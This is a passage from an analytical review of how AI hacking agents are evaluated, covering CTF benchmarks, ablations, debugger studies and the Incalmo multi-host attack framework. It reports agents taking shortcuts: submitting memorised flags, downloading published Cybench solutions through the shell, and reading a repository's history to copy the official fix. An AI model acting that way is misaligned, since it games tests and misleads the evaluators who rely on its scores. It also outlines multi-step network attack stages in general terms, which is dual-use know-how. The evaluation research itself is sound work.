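One difference is the set of puzzles. Palisade excluded 12 that needed unavailable internet resources, two that required the model to interpret images, and one whose recorded answer was out of date. On the remaining 85, EnIGMA's score would be 57 (67%) if it had solved all 15 excluded puzzles and 72 (85%) if it had solved none of them. Palisade's lead on the shared set is therefore between 9 and 24 puzzles.

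The lower end of EnIGMA's range is unlikely, since some of the 15 puzzles Palisade excluded were probably impossible for any agent. But *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repaired several faulty puzzles and ended up with 91 that worked, so at least six of the 15 could run after repairs.

Palisade also allowed more attempts. With the original simple agent, going from one attempt to ten added 13 puzzles for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-4o, a gain equal to much of the possible gap with EnIGMA. A stronger agent would gain less because it has fewer unsolved puzzles left. An early version of Palisade's ReAct agent, with ten turns and GPT-4o as its only model, solved 83%. If that was a single-attempt score, it falls within EnIGMA's possible range.

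The models differed too. Palisade used o1-preview to write the plans and GPT-4o to choose the actions. With the original agent and one attempt per puzzle, o1-preview had solved 49 puzzles and GPT-4o had solved 26. EnIGMA's team had tested several models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall.

InterCode-CTF is also a poor test of a debugger. Only one of Palisade's 85 puzzles was in the binary exploitation category, where the solver attacks a compiled program and often needs to inspect its memory. Zhuo and colleagues used versions of the benchmarks in which this category accounts for 2 of 91 puzzles in InterCode-CTF and 38 of 192 in NYU CTF Bench, a university-level set. A debugger can also help with reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but Palisade's agent solved 25 of the 26 reverse engineering puzzles without one. EnIGMA's tools could have made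 little difference here even if they were valuable on harder puzzles.

### Palisade's ablation

Palisade changed one part of its final agent at a time and measured the result:

| Change to the agent | Puzzles solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional packages | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
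| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini chooses the actions instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. A score of 95% on 85 puzzles has a standard error (a measure of how much a score varies by chance) of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 85), or about 2.4 percentage points. Removing the plan lowered the score by three puzzles, or 3.5 points. But both scores vary by chance, so the standard error of their difference is larger, almost 4 points if the scores are treated as independent.

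Both versions attempted the same puzzles, so a paired test is more precise. It uses only the puzzles that one version solved and the other didn't. If planning had no effect, either version would be equally likely to solve each of these. In the case most favourable to planning, there were only three such puzzles, and the agent with the plan solved them all. Chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). For the eight puzzles lost without structured output, the same best-case calculation gives less than 1%, so the effect of structured output is probably real, as is the effect of the smaller model.

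Many of the failures without structured output were probably spurious in METR's sense, since structured output only helps agents format commands and flags.

The ablation may also understate what each part contributes, because allowing five attempts can obscure a large loss of reliability. If removing a tool cut the chance of solving a puzzle from 80% to 50% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in five attempts would fall only from nearly 100% to 97%. The full agent had only four puzzles left to solve, so no added tool could have raised its score by more than four puzzles. Palisade did not test a version with interactive tools, so the ablation does not estimate their effect.

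### Memorised flags

InterCode-CTF had been public since 2023, and Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of its answers in training. One of their agents, based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes submitted flags from unrelated puzzles when it was stuck. In another run, the agent used the web address from a different puzzle and found that puzzle's flag instead.

To check, the researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles. It got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that those puzzles were easy. They considered the results inconclusive but thought the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

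Memorised flags cannot explain the high score on their own. Even if the agent had memorised all nine, it solved at least 72 of the other 76 puzzles (95%). But many people publish their solutions to CTF puzzles, and the check would not detect a model that had read one and remembered the method but not the flag. This could have helped EnIGMA too, so it casts more doubt on the scores as a measure of skill than on the comparison between the two agents.

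### EnIGMA and other agents with the same model

Later studies compared EnIGMA with agents that had no comparable tools or a very different design. *CyberGym* (2025) tested four agents: EnIGMA, the *Cybench* agent, and two general coding agents, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each agent received a description of a known vulnerability in real software and had to produce an input that triggered it. All four used GPT-4.1, at an average cost of about $2 per task.

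The four agents had similar success rates, so EnIGMA's specialised tools brought no obvious advantage, even though these tasks mostly involved memory errors in C and C++. Together the agents solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best individual score, which *CyberGym* takes as a sign of complementary abilities. But four runs of one agent would also solve more tasks than a single run, so some of the increase comes from the extra attempts.

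EnIGMA ranks below D-CIPHER, a CTF system that divides the work among three agents, in one paper and above it in another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists reported scores on NYU CTF Bench of 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA, and credits the division of labour for the difference. *CTFusion* (2026) ran both systems with the same three models and up to three attempts per puzzle. EnIGMA scored higher with every model, averaging 16.3% to D-CIPHER's 12.6%. It also led on puzzles from five live competitions, 7.2% to 5.3%. Published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if the models and budgets differ.

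Two agents with the same model and tools can also perform differently. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compared two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, on attacks against operating systems, using the same model, prompt, added tools and limit on tool calls. In 70 matched pairs of runs, Claude Code succeeded 31 times and OpenCode 20. Claude Code alone succeeded in 17 pairs and OpenCode alone in 6. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3.5% of the time.

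The gap between Claude Code and OpenCode came mainly from a group of Linux tasks, while OpenCode was slightly ahead on the matched Windows tasks. Only Claude Code solved ten of the tasks in that Linux group. On those ten, OpenCode made about twice as many tool calls but submitted a solution for final checking only half the time. A difference between EnIGMA and another agent could likewise come from how the scaffold organises the work.

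Training can also change how well a model uses a particular interface. Zhuo and colleagues trained open models on simulated CTF transcripts written in EnIGMA's format, then tested them in an improved version of EnIGMA's scaffold. Qwen3-32B's score on InterCode-CTF rose from 65.9% to 82.4%. Both scores came from the same scaffold, so the gain came entirely from training, but part of it may reflect familiarity with EnIGMA's format rather than better hacking. The researchers also replaced EnIGMA's limit of $3 per puzzle with a limit of 40 turns, since a spending limit gives cheap models more turns than expensive ones.

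### Debuggers for agents that repair software

The most careful tests of debuggers come from software repair, so they are only a partial guide to hacking. A repair agent can add a print statement to the source code to see a variable's value, but an agent attacking a compiled program may have no source code to edit. A debugger could therefore be more useful in a CTF challenge than in these tests.

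*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that could view files, edit them and run the tests with one that could also use pdb, Python's standard debugger. Each agent attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench three times. With the debugger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate rose from 37.2% to 48.4% and o1-preview's from 10.7% to 30.2%, while GPT-4o's fell from 19.1% to 17.2%. When the debugger became available only after five attempted edits, GPT-4o reached 23.6% and Claude 52.1%.

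The study compared nearly identical agents with and without pdb, but neither had a shell. Without pdb, an agent had to edit the program to print a variable's value, which used one of its ten permitted edits. With pdb, it could inspect variables and run its own Python code without making an edit. The experiment therefore shows how much a debugger helps an agent with few other ways to investigate, but not how much it would help an agent that has a shell.

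Other researchers concluded that the debugger's interface was part of the problem. *InspectCoder* (2025) found that models often lost track of the debugger's state and kept repeating invalid commands. It adds software between the model and pdb that tracks the state, reports it to the model and blocks commands that make no sense at that point. Without this layer, the repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7%. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) replaced line-by-line stepping with commands that show what happened during a whole function call, because its designers considered small steps a waste of an agent's budget. Both interfaces abstract more than EnIGMA's debugger, which keeps the usual step-by-step commands.

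*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) gives the debugger to a subagent instead of the main agent. The main agent asks a question about the running program, such as why a condition is true, and the subagent investigates. The subagent has its own prompt and context window and can take up to 25 steps in the debugger before it must answer. One of its tools builds the program, starts the test and attaches the debugger in a single action, because separate tools for these steps often failed. In the strictest version, the main agent cannot edit any file until it has called the subagent at least once.

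The researchers compared four versions on 186 Java bugs:

| Version | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger given directly to the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugging subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent, with editing locked until first use | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Giving the debugger directly to the main agent did not help, and Sonnet's score fell by 11 points. In the runs Garg and Huang inspected to explain this, the agent used the debugging tools on only 17 bugs. It fixed 14 of them, while the agent without a debugger fixed 11. If these were Sonnet's runs, the whole drop came from bugs on which it never used the debugger. The longer list of tools may have distracted it, or the difference may be partly chance.

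The largest gains came from locking the editor, which made the agents call the subagent on about 99% of the bugs. But the lock also forced the agents to investigate before changing anything, and the subagent added a second context window and more computation. Total token use nearly tripled for GPT-5 but rose by only about 13% for Sonnet. The whole arrangement worked on these bugs, but Garg and Huang did not test a subagent that investigated with ordinary shell commands under the same lock, so it is unclear whether the debugger was responsible for the gains.

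Recent models seldom choose a debugger when they can run the program. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted single-line faults in short Python programs and asked OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open model Qwen 3.8 to find them. They also made the programs harder to read without changing their behavior. In these rewritten programs, the models found between 96.7% and 99.9% of the faults by reading the code alone.

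With optional tools, Luna's accuracy rose by 1.5 points and Qwen's by 1.3, while Sol stayed at 99.9%. The models used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs, and otherwise ran short test scripts or used no tools. Instructing them to gather evidence with the tools added at most another 0.6 points, and these runs used 15 to 27 times as many tokens as runs without tools. The models were given scripts and the debugger together, so the accuracy figures don't separate their effects, but the low rate of debugger use suggests that running scripts provided most of the benefit. The programs were short, and the scores left little room for improvement.

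Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran the most direct comparison between a debugger and a shell. They tested two open models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Every agent had the same prompts, budget and basic tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. One version added a shell, another replaced the shell with pdb and limited Python execution, and a third had both the shell and pdb. The figures are averages over three runs:

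| Version | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger instead of shell | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and debugger | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Adding pdb to the shell raised the scores by only 1.4 and 1.2 points, about as much as scores varied from run to run. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of a debugger on an agent that already has a shell. The comparison between the shell and the debugger is slightly less controlled, because the debugger-only agent was the only one that had to use its tool before it could edit files. Magnuson and colleagues added that rule after early versions edited files without looking at the program's state.

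The researchers also tested whether the shell and the debugger solved different problems. For each task, they estimated the chance that at least one of two runs would succeed, then averaged the results across tasks. For Nemotron, one shell run plus one debugger run gave 60.3%, compared with 62.7% for two shell runs. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 60.0% and 64.7%. Most of the apparent difference between the sets of problems the two agents solved in single runs disappeared when the researchers pooled three runs of each. In an earlier single-run pilot, Nemotron had scored higher with the debugger (57.0%) than with the shell (55.6%).

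These results may partly reflect the models' training. Magnuson and colleagues don't know how much training either model had with each tool, and Nemotron's training data included material from SWE-bench Verified. Training on debugger use could change the outcome. The shell's flexibility also caused a problem in one early run, when Nemotron's agent searched the project's version history, found the official fix and applied it. The researchers then removed the history from the test environment and blocked the command used to read it.

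## Changing and removing an agent's general-purpose tools

The software-repair tests showed that a debugger adds little once an agent has a shell. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers removed the shell or the Python tool from hacking agents. As part of this project of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two unidentified, openly released models, called E and F. Both models date from mid-2025 or earlier, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) first appeared in July of that year.

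Each agent made ten attempts at 79 InterCode-CTF puzzles and at the 40 in *Cybench*, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers then changed one setting at a time.

### Removing the shell or Python

The agents had separate tools for running shell commands and Python scripts, plus a text editor and a tool for giving up. One variation removed the shell tool from the scaffold, and another removed the Python tool. The shell and Python both stayed installed on the sandbox computer, and the prompt still listed both tools as available.

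Removing a tool lowered success rates somewhat. Model E's rate fell most without the shell, while model F did about equally well whichever tool was missing. The agents usually worked around the missing tool easily, by running shell commands from Python or Python from the shell. They also relied more on the text editor, which E used about seven times as often without the shell and F nearly twice as often.

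The experiment therefore removed a convenient way to run each program, but the agents could still run it. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests should uninstall Python or prevent it from starting shell commands. When Magnuson and colleagues replaced the shell with a debugger, their agents had fewer such workarounds, which may be why both agents scored clearly lower.

The misleading prompt makes the results harder to interpret. Agents sometimes called the removed tool, probably because the prompt still mentioned it, and each call produced an error. Some of the lost performance may come from the prompt rather than the missing tool. A third version, with the tool removed and the prompt corrected, would have separated the two effects.

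The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the variations together and found no significant effect from removing a tool. But the version they chose estimated a single effect of tool access for both E and F. Only the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, could differ between them. The analysis was therefore poorly suited to detecting a loss that mainly affected E. Scores on *Cybench* also had little room to fall, since E solved only about 10% of the puzzles and F about 8% with all their tools.

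### The cost of a workaround

Token use rose far more than success fell. On InterCode-CTF, removing Python added 604 million tokens for model E, which Seah and colleagues describe as a 13-fold increase, and 372 million for model F, a 120-fold increase. Over 790 attempts, that averages about 765,000 extra tokens per attempt for E and 470,000 for F.

The multiples are hard to reconcile with other figures from the exercise. If 372 million extra tokens amount to a 120-fold increase, F originally used about 3 million tokens in total, or 4,000 per attempt. Yet F reached its token limit in about 4% of its InterCode-CTF runs, and two runs at the 2.5-million-token limit would alone have used 5 million. E's figures have the same problem. The comparison may have counted tokens differently or covered different runs. It is safer to conclude only that removing Python greatly increased the agents' token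 use.

The success rate doesn't reflect this extra token use if the token limit is high enough. Suppose an agent needs 60,000 tokens to solve a puzzle with Python and 780,000, or 13 times as many, without it. Python appears to make no difference under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, because the agent succeeds either way, but it appears essential under a limit of 500,000, so an evaluator who tests only one limit could reach either conclusion.

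*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how a lower spending limit affects agents' success rates, without removing any tools. The study gave agents up to $2.10 per attempt on *Cybench*, then rescored the same runs as if the limit had been $0.80. The success rate fell by 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 10.3 for the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash. It fell by only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, because most of that model's successes had cost less than $0.80. The agents did not know their spending limit, and might have economised and lost less if they had.

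Seah and colleagues rescored their ordinary runs in a similar way but published no such results for the runs without tools, so it is unclear how many successes a tighter limit would have removed. The extra tokens may have gone mostly into attempts that would have failed anyway, since failed runs were much longer even with all the tools. With the standard prompt, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs averaged 28.

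### Truncated output, repeated actions and broken puzzles

In the ordinary runs, the scaffold also cut off about 3% of shell outputs for both models. It cut off 7.4% of Python outputs for E but only 1.7% for F, which suggests that E's scripts printed more. The researchers did not test longer outputs, so they could not say how many puzzles the models failed because of truncation.

The two models also failed in different ways. E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of attempts, compared with 12.4% for F. E's reasoning also stalled more often. Two consecutive steps shared more than 75% of their text in 55.3% of its attempts, compared with 3.6% for F. F was more likely to give up, and did so in about 40% of its failed runs. In a third of its attempts, F also called a tool that had never existed, compared with 2% for E.

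These habits affect how much difference a missing tool makes. A model that repeats a failed call will use many tokens on the same error, while one that gives up early will use few but may miss a workaround. The habits also explain why E gained almost nothing from a doubled budget on *Cybench*, even though it often used up the original one.

Some puzzles were faulty. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the sandbox could not reach, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary browser. Both agents failed that puzzle all ten times. Palisade had left such puzzles out of its own InterCode-CTF test.

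To estimate how common these faults were, the researchers searched the InterCode-CTF records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". These phrases appeared in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. A match doesn't prove that a fault caused the failure, since a badly written script can also time out, and an agent could often solve the puzzle another way.

Even so, the faults could have affected the comparison between the models. With the ordinary prompt, E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts and F in 56.5%. If every failure with a matching phrase had been a success, E would have scored about 72% and F about 74%. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the faults make E's 11-point lead less certain. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends checking that success is possible on every task and considering whether to exclude tasks where environment faults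 repeatedly cause failures.

### Changing the prompt

The researchers tried several prompts on model E and selected two for a comparison with both models. One added instructions to reason in a chain of steps. The other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. Neither helped on InterCode-CTF:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Chain-of-thought instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
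| Step-by-step reasoning with an example | 62.8% | 50.8% |

On *Cybench*, E's score fell from 10.5% to 9.0% with the first new prompt and to 10.0% with the second. F's score fell from 8.2% to 7.7% with the second.

The larger drops on InterCode-CTF are probably more than luck. Each score averages ten rounds of the 79 puzzles, and single-round scores had a standard deviation of 5.5 points in the most variable condition. The standard error of a difference between two averages is then at most about 2.5 points (5.5 × √(2/10)). Model E lost 5.5 points with the chain-of-thought prompt and Model F lost 5.7 with the worked example, both more than twice that standard error. This calculation covers only these puzzles and these exact prompts. The researchers found no significant overall effect of prompts, but as with the tools, their statistical model estimated a single effect across both models and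 both benchmarks.

Each new prompt also lengthened E's successful runs, from about 16 of its own messages to 19, while F's stayed at 10 or 11. The exercise does not show why the scores fell. Models that already reason before acting may gain little from being told to, and a worked example can steer them toward a method that doesn't fit the puzzle.

In the temperature results, a difference in settings could be mistaken for a difference between models. On InterCode-CTF, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 more than doubled the number of distinct actions model E tried but lowered its score by about 39%, while model F's score barely changed. However, only F ran with two additional settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely words, which may have kept its score stable. The detailed analysis also identifies E as the model sensitive to temperature, but the list of key findings and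 UK AISI's summary name F.

Two models are too few to show how agents in general respond to such changes. Seah and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other model families or to larger, closed models. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether E's dependence on the shell is related to its size, training or tool-call format. The exercise does show that both models could often work around a missing tool, though doing so could use a lot of resources.

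### The scaffold comparison in *Cybench*

In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested three variations of their original *Cybench* agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the original agent's replies had five parts: a reflection on the last output, a plan, a thought about the next step, a log of earlier actions, and the action itself. The first variation kept only the action, the second replaced separate shell commands with the pseudoterminal, and the third added web search.

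They tested every version in two modes. In the guided mode, the agent answered a series of smaller questions that led up to the flag, such as which file contained the flaw. The table shows how many of the 40 flags the agents found in the best of three attempts:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, unguided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-part reply | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
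| Action only | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Web search | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The pseudoterminal and web search each helped Claude and hurt GPT-4o in both modes, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. But the differences are small, the largest being Claude's gain of four puzzles with the pseudoterminal in guided mode. Even if Claude solved four new puzzles and failed none it had solved before, chance would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight (2 × ½⁴).

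Scores on the smaller questions are a more detailed measure, and they support only part of the conclusion. With the pseudoterminal, GPT-4o's score fell from 40.1% to 27.1%, which fits its loss of flags, but Claude's also fell slightly, from 51.1% to 49.1%. With web search, GPT-4o's score rose by two points and Claude's fell by about one, the reverse of their changes in flags. The evidence that the pseudoterminal hurt GPT-4o is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped Claude, and web search had no consistent effect on either.

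According to the run records, GPT-4o had difficulty with the pseudoterminal's input format. A pseudoterminal behaves like a keyboard, so the model had to end each command with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In one attempt, GPT-4o left out the newline, and the terminal waited for more input. The scaffold reported that it had received no output for 30 seconds, and GPT-4o took this to mean that the environment was broken. It used eight more of its 15 steps before adding the newline, then left it out again. In another attempt at the same puzzle, it formatted every command correctly.

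A scaffold that added the newline itself, or a message that the command was incomplete, might have prevented this failure, which had little to do with hacking skill. Claude formatted its commands consistently and used the extra control. On the hardest puzzle, it interrupted a network scan that was taking too long, although it never found the flag.

Removing the written reasoning caused a different kind of error. In one puzzle, the flag was split into fragments hidden in a script. With the five-part reply, GPT-4o decoded one fragment, identified it as incomplete and looked for the rest. With actions only, it submitted an incomplete or wrongly decoded answer in all three attempts.

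This doesn't necessarily conflict with the joint exercise, in which extra reasoning instructions lowered scores. *Cybench* removed nearly all written reasoning from older models, while the exercise added instructions to agents that could already reason. The *Cybench* agent also relied on its plan and log to remember anything older than its last few steps. Without them, one agent kept rereading the same files. The action-only result therefore reflects the loss of both reasoning and notes, and an agent that keeps its full history might show a smaller drop in score.

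Web search raises another problem, because the competitions' organisers had published detailed solutions to many of the puzzles. The US standards agency NIST later found that GPT-5 had used online solutions on *Cybench* in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one. In one example, GPT-5 fetched a published solution without a search tool, using an ordinary download program in the shell, and submitted the flag it contained. NIST estimates that such shortcuts account for at least 0.3% of its *Cybench* runs, too few to change a score much. But withholding a search tool doesn't keep an agent offline if its shell can reach the internet.

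### *Cybench* scores in 2026

The best model solved 17.5% of *Cybench* in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model solved all 35 puzzles it was given, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out the other puzzles because its infrastructure could not run them, and it now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative about the strongest models. It also found that its earlier tests had marked some correct answers wrong, so better grading may explain part of the apparent progress since its older reports.

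High scores no longer require special tools. Kassianik and colleagues gave their agents only a shell, Python and a way to submit answers, and GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of 39 puzzles, averaged over three attempts. The open models DeepSeek v4 Flash and Kimi K3 each solved about 86%. These agents had much larger budgets than the 2024 ones. Yet models E and F scored only about 10% and 8% with similar tools and millions of tokens, so the larger budgets cannot explain most of the rise, and better models probably account for much of it.

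Refusals now affect some scores more than tools do. Claude Fable 5 scored zero in the same study because it refused all 117 attempts before using a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and scored 9.4%. In a later run, after the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, it scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but the first score didn't measure the model's ability.

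RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that CTF tests may be approaching their ceiling, and calls for tests with active defenders. At the ceiling, adding a tool cannot raise an agent's score, and removing one may not lower it, because a strong agent may work around the loss. Tool-call counts still show differences in effort. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 and scored eight points lower.

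## Incalmo: high-level actions for attacks across many hosts

A CTF puzzle usually ends once the agent has exploited one program or found one file. An attack on an organisation's network usually has to continue to other machines, because the first one the attacker reaches rarely holds anything valuable. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested whether language models could carry out such attacks from start to finish, and found that the models almost always failed when given only a shell.

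The researchers then built Incalmo, an abstraction layer, so that the model would not have to write the commands itself. With Incalmo, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached valuable data or machines in 37 of 40 simulated networks, compared with 3 of 40 for an agent with a shell and an expert-written prompt. This gap is much larger than the gain of about a point from adding a debugger to software-repair agents that already had a shell. But Incalmo also contains working exploits for the flaws in the test networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of high-level actions.

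### What an attack on many hosts involves

The 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax followed this pattern. The attackers entered a web server through a flaw in Apache Struts, a web application framework. Anthropic points out that the flaw had been disclosed months earlier. On one server, they found an unprotected file with login details for 48 databases on a separate network. They used those details to reach the databases and copy personal data.

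The difficulty was in combining these steps, none of which required a new discovery. An attacker starts without a map of the network and has to enter the web server and read the right file to learn that the databases exist. The attacker must then track which machines exist, which ones are under control and which login details work where. Errors also affect later steps. If a scan with the wrong settings reports no flaws on the web server, the attacker never sees the file that reveals the databases.

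The shortest route to the first stolen record has about six steps: scan the network, enter a web server, find the login details, log in to a database, find the data and copy it out. If each step succeeds with probability q and the agent cannot recover from a failure, the attack succeeds with probability q⁶, which is about 12% when q is 70% and about 74% when q is 95%. Real agents can retry, so the calculation exaggerates the effect of errors, but it shows why making each step more reliable could make the attack much more likely to succeed.

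### The MHBench networks

To test agents on such attacks, the researchers built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. They designed ten of the networks by hand, using reports of real breaches, common office layouts and earlier research. The Equifax network has two web servers and 48 databases filled with fake personal data. Another is based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator. In that network, the agent starts on an office computer and has to reach five machines that control physical equipment.

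Other networks are more abstract. In one chain of 25 hosts, each host stores the login details for another, so the agent has to move from host to host. In a star topology, all 25 hosts are on the same network, and each has one of three weaknesses. Harder variants of both require the agent to gain administrator rights on a host before it can read the data.

Every network contains critical assets, either data to steal or key hosts to control. The researchers represent the possible attacks on a network as an attack graph, a map of the states an attacker can reach and the actions that lead from one to the next. In the simpler chain network, each host contributes four states: the attacker has found its login details, has control of it, has found its data, and has copied the data out. The network has 25 hosts, so its graph has 100 states, and an agent that steals data from one host and stops has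 covered only 4% of them.

The three measures of an agent's results on these networks are whether it acquired at least one critical asset, whether it acquired all of them, and what share of the attack graph it covered. The third measure also counts progress by an agent that acquired no critical assets.

Outside researchers could not check the early results on the same networks. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of attack planning for cyber defence exercises, found only one benchmark with multi-host attacks, MHBench, which was not yet public at the time of the study's tests. The study instead used a network from a real exercise, with 11 servers, 30 Windows client computers and five network appliances.

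### Why agents with only a shell failed

The researchers first tried existing approaches with strong models of the time, including Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These approaches included PentestGPT, a system that uses language models to guide penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), and the attack prompt from CyberSecEval 3, a later edition of Meta's hacking tests. The researchers also wrote their own prompt, in which they gave the model a shell, told it that it was an expert tester and asked it to work step by step and recover from errors.

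The CyberSecEval 3 prompt was a poor match for these networks because it instructed the model to look for weaknesses in Windows. The flaws in the hand-built networks include several in sudo, a program that grants administrator rights on Linux and similar systems. The researchers' own prompt is a fairer baseline because it states the goal in almost the same words as Incalmo's prompt, so a vaguer goal cannot explain the difference in results.

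To find out what went wrong, the researchers wrote a successful attack by hand and compared the agents' commands with it. A command counted as irrelevant if the hand-written attack never used that type on that host. A relevant command counted as wrongly carried out if it had the wrong settings or its output lacked the expected result.

Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the agents' actions were irrelevant, and 6% to 41% were relevant but carried out incorrectly. For example, agents tried to guess passwords where guessing could not work, or attacked services that had no vulnerability. When they chose a suitable scan, they often gave it settings that could not reveal the vulnerability. In an earlier version of the analysis, 229 of the 235 commands that were both relevant and correct were scans that only located hosts.

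The share of irrelevant commands probably overstates how badly the models planned. The researchers knew where the flaws were when they wrote their attack, while the agents had to find them. A skilled human tester would also try some attacks that fail, and this method would label those attempts irrelevant. The researchers looked for routes their own attack might have missed and found none in the two networks they examined, but sensible exploration would still be counted as irrelevant. Having human testers attack the same networks would show how many irrelevant commands are normal.

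Some failures, though, clearly came from bad strategy. In one run that Anthropic describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched its own machine for passwords, concluded the environment was too restricted, and gave up without ever scanning the network it was supposed to attack.

The shell agents had two further problems that would seldom show up in a short puzzle. Their control of hosts was fragile, so they could lose a machine they had already broken into. Their context also grew too long as output from commands on many hosts accumulated. A scaffold can shorten the history, but if that removes one set of login details, the agent may lose its only route to part of the network.

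### Separating planning from execution

Incalmo leaves the planning to a language model and gives the execution to ordinary software. The model can request five kinds of task, which the researchers based on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques from the research organisation MITRE:

- scan a network for hosts and the services they run
- move from one host to another
- gain higher privileges on a host
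- search a host for useful information, such as login details or critical data
- copy data out of the network

A program called a task agent carries out each task. Despite the name, task agents in the standard version are fixed code and contain no language model. To move from a web server to a database, the planner names only the two hosts. The task agent looks up which login details or known flaws could work, selects a method, runs the low-level steps and records the result. The same request therefore works on different networks, even if the method of entry differs.

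Three services keep track of the attack. The first stores what the agent has learned about the network, including hosts, their services and login details. Software reads the output of every low-level step and updates this record, so the planner doesn't have to search thousands of lines for a relevant one. The second service uses this record to find possible attack paths. Conventional attack-graph tools work from a complete map of the network, which an attacker doesn't have, so the researchers wrote one that searches again as the map grows. It tries every combination, which they considered fast enough for networks with hundreds of hosts. The third service manages the hosts under the agent's control.

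The services address the shell agents' fragile control and overlong context. The paths are meant to reduce irrelevant actions, and the fixed task agents to prevent badly formed commands.

The planner communicates with Incalmo by writing short Python programs. Each program either requests tasks or queries one of the services, for example to find which hosts are not yet under control. Incalmo runs the program and returns the result, or an error message if the program is faulty. Because a program can contain a loop, the model can request the same two tasks for dozens of hosts in a single reply. With a shell, an agent might need many separate commands for each host and would have to read the output of each one.

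The planner learns this interface from its prompt. In an earlier version, the prompt included 147 lines of documentation on the tasks, the questions and the kinds of information in the record. This documentation also amounts to an outline of an attack, since it lists only the main steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scanned the target network in Anthropic's shell run, but did so almost immediately with Incalmo. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model what kinds of steps to consider.

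In Incalmo, the language model never writes commands, but dividing an agent into a planner and an executor doesn't necessarily give the planner simpler actions. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) examines a system in which a language model plans the attack and proposes commands, an executor runs them as given, and a validator checks the evidence against a success criterion. The model in that system still has to get the commands right.

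### The Equifax simulation step by step

In a published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked the Equifax network through Incalmo. The model started with only the goal and one range of network addresses. It first queried the list of hosts it controlled, which contained a single machine outside the target network. It then requested a scan of the address range, which found two web servers.

Next, the model requested a move onto one of the servers without checking whether the server was vulnerable, although it could have queried the service that finds attack paths. Incalmo identified the Struts flaw, ran the exploit and reported that the model now controlled the server. The model searched that server and found login details for the 48 databases. It moved to the first database, searched it, found the data and copied it out, then repeated this for the other 47.

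The model chose a sensible order of actions, recognised that the login details led to a new network, and continued until it had all the data. It did not need to identify Struts or its flaw. According to Anthropic, the toolkit supplied pre-programmed vulnerability information, and the model needed no domain knowledge for that step.

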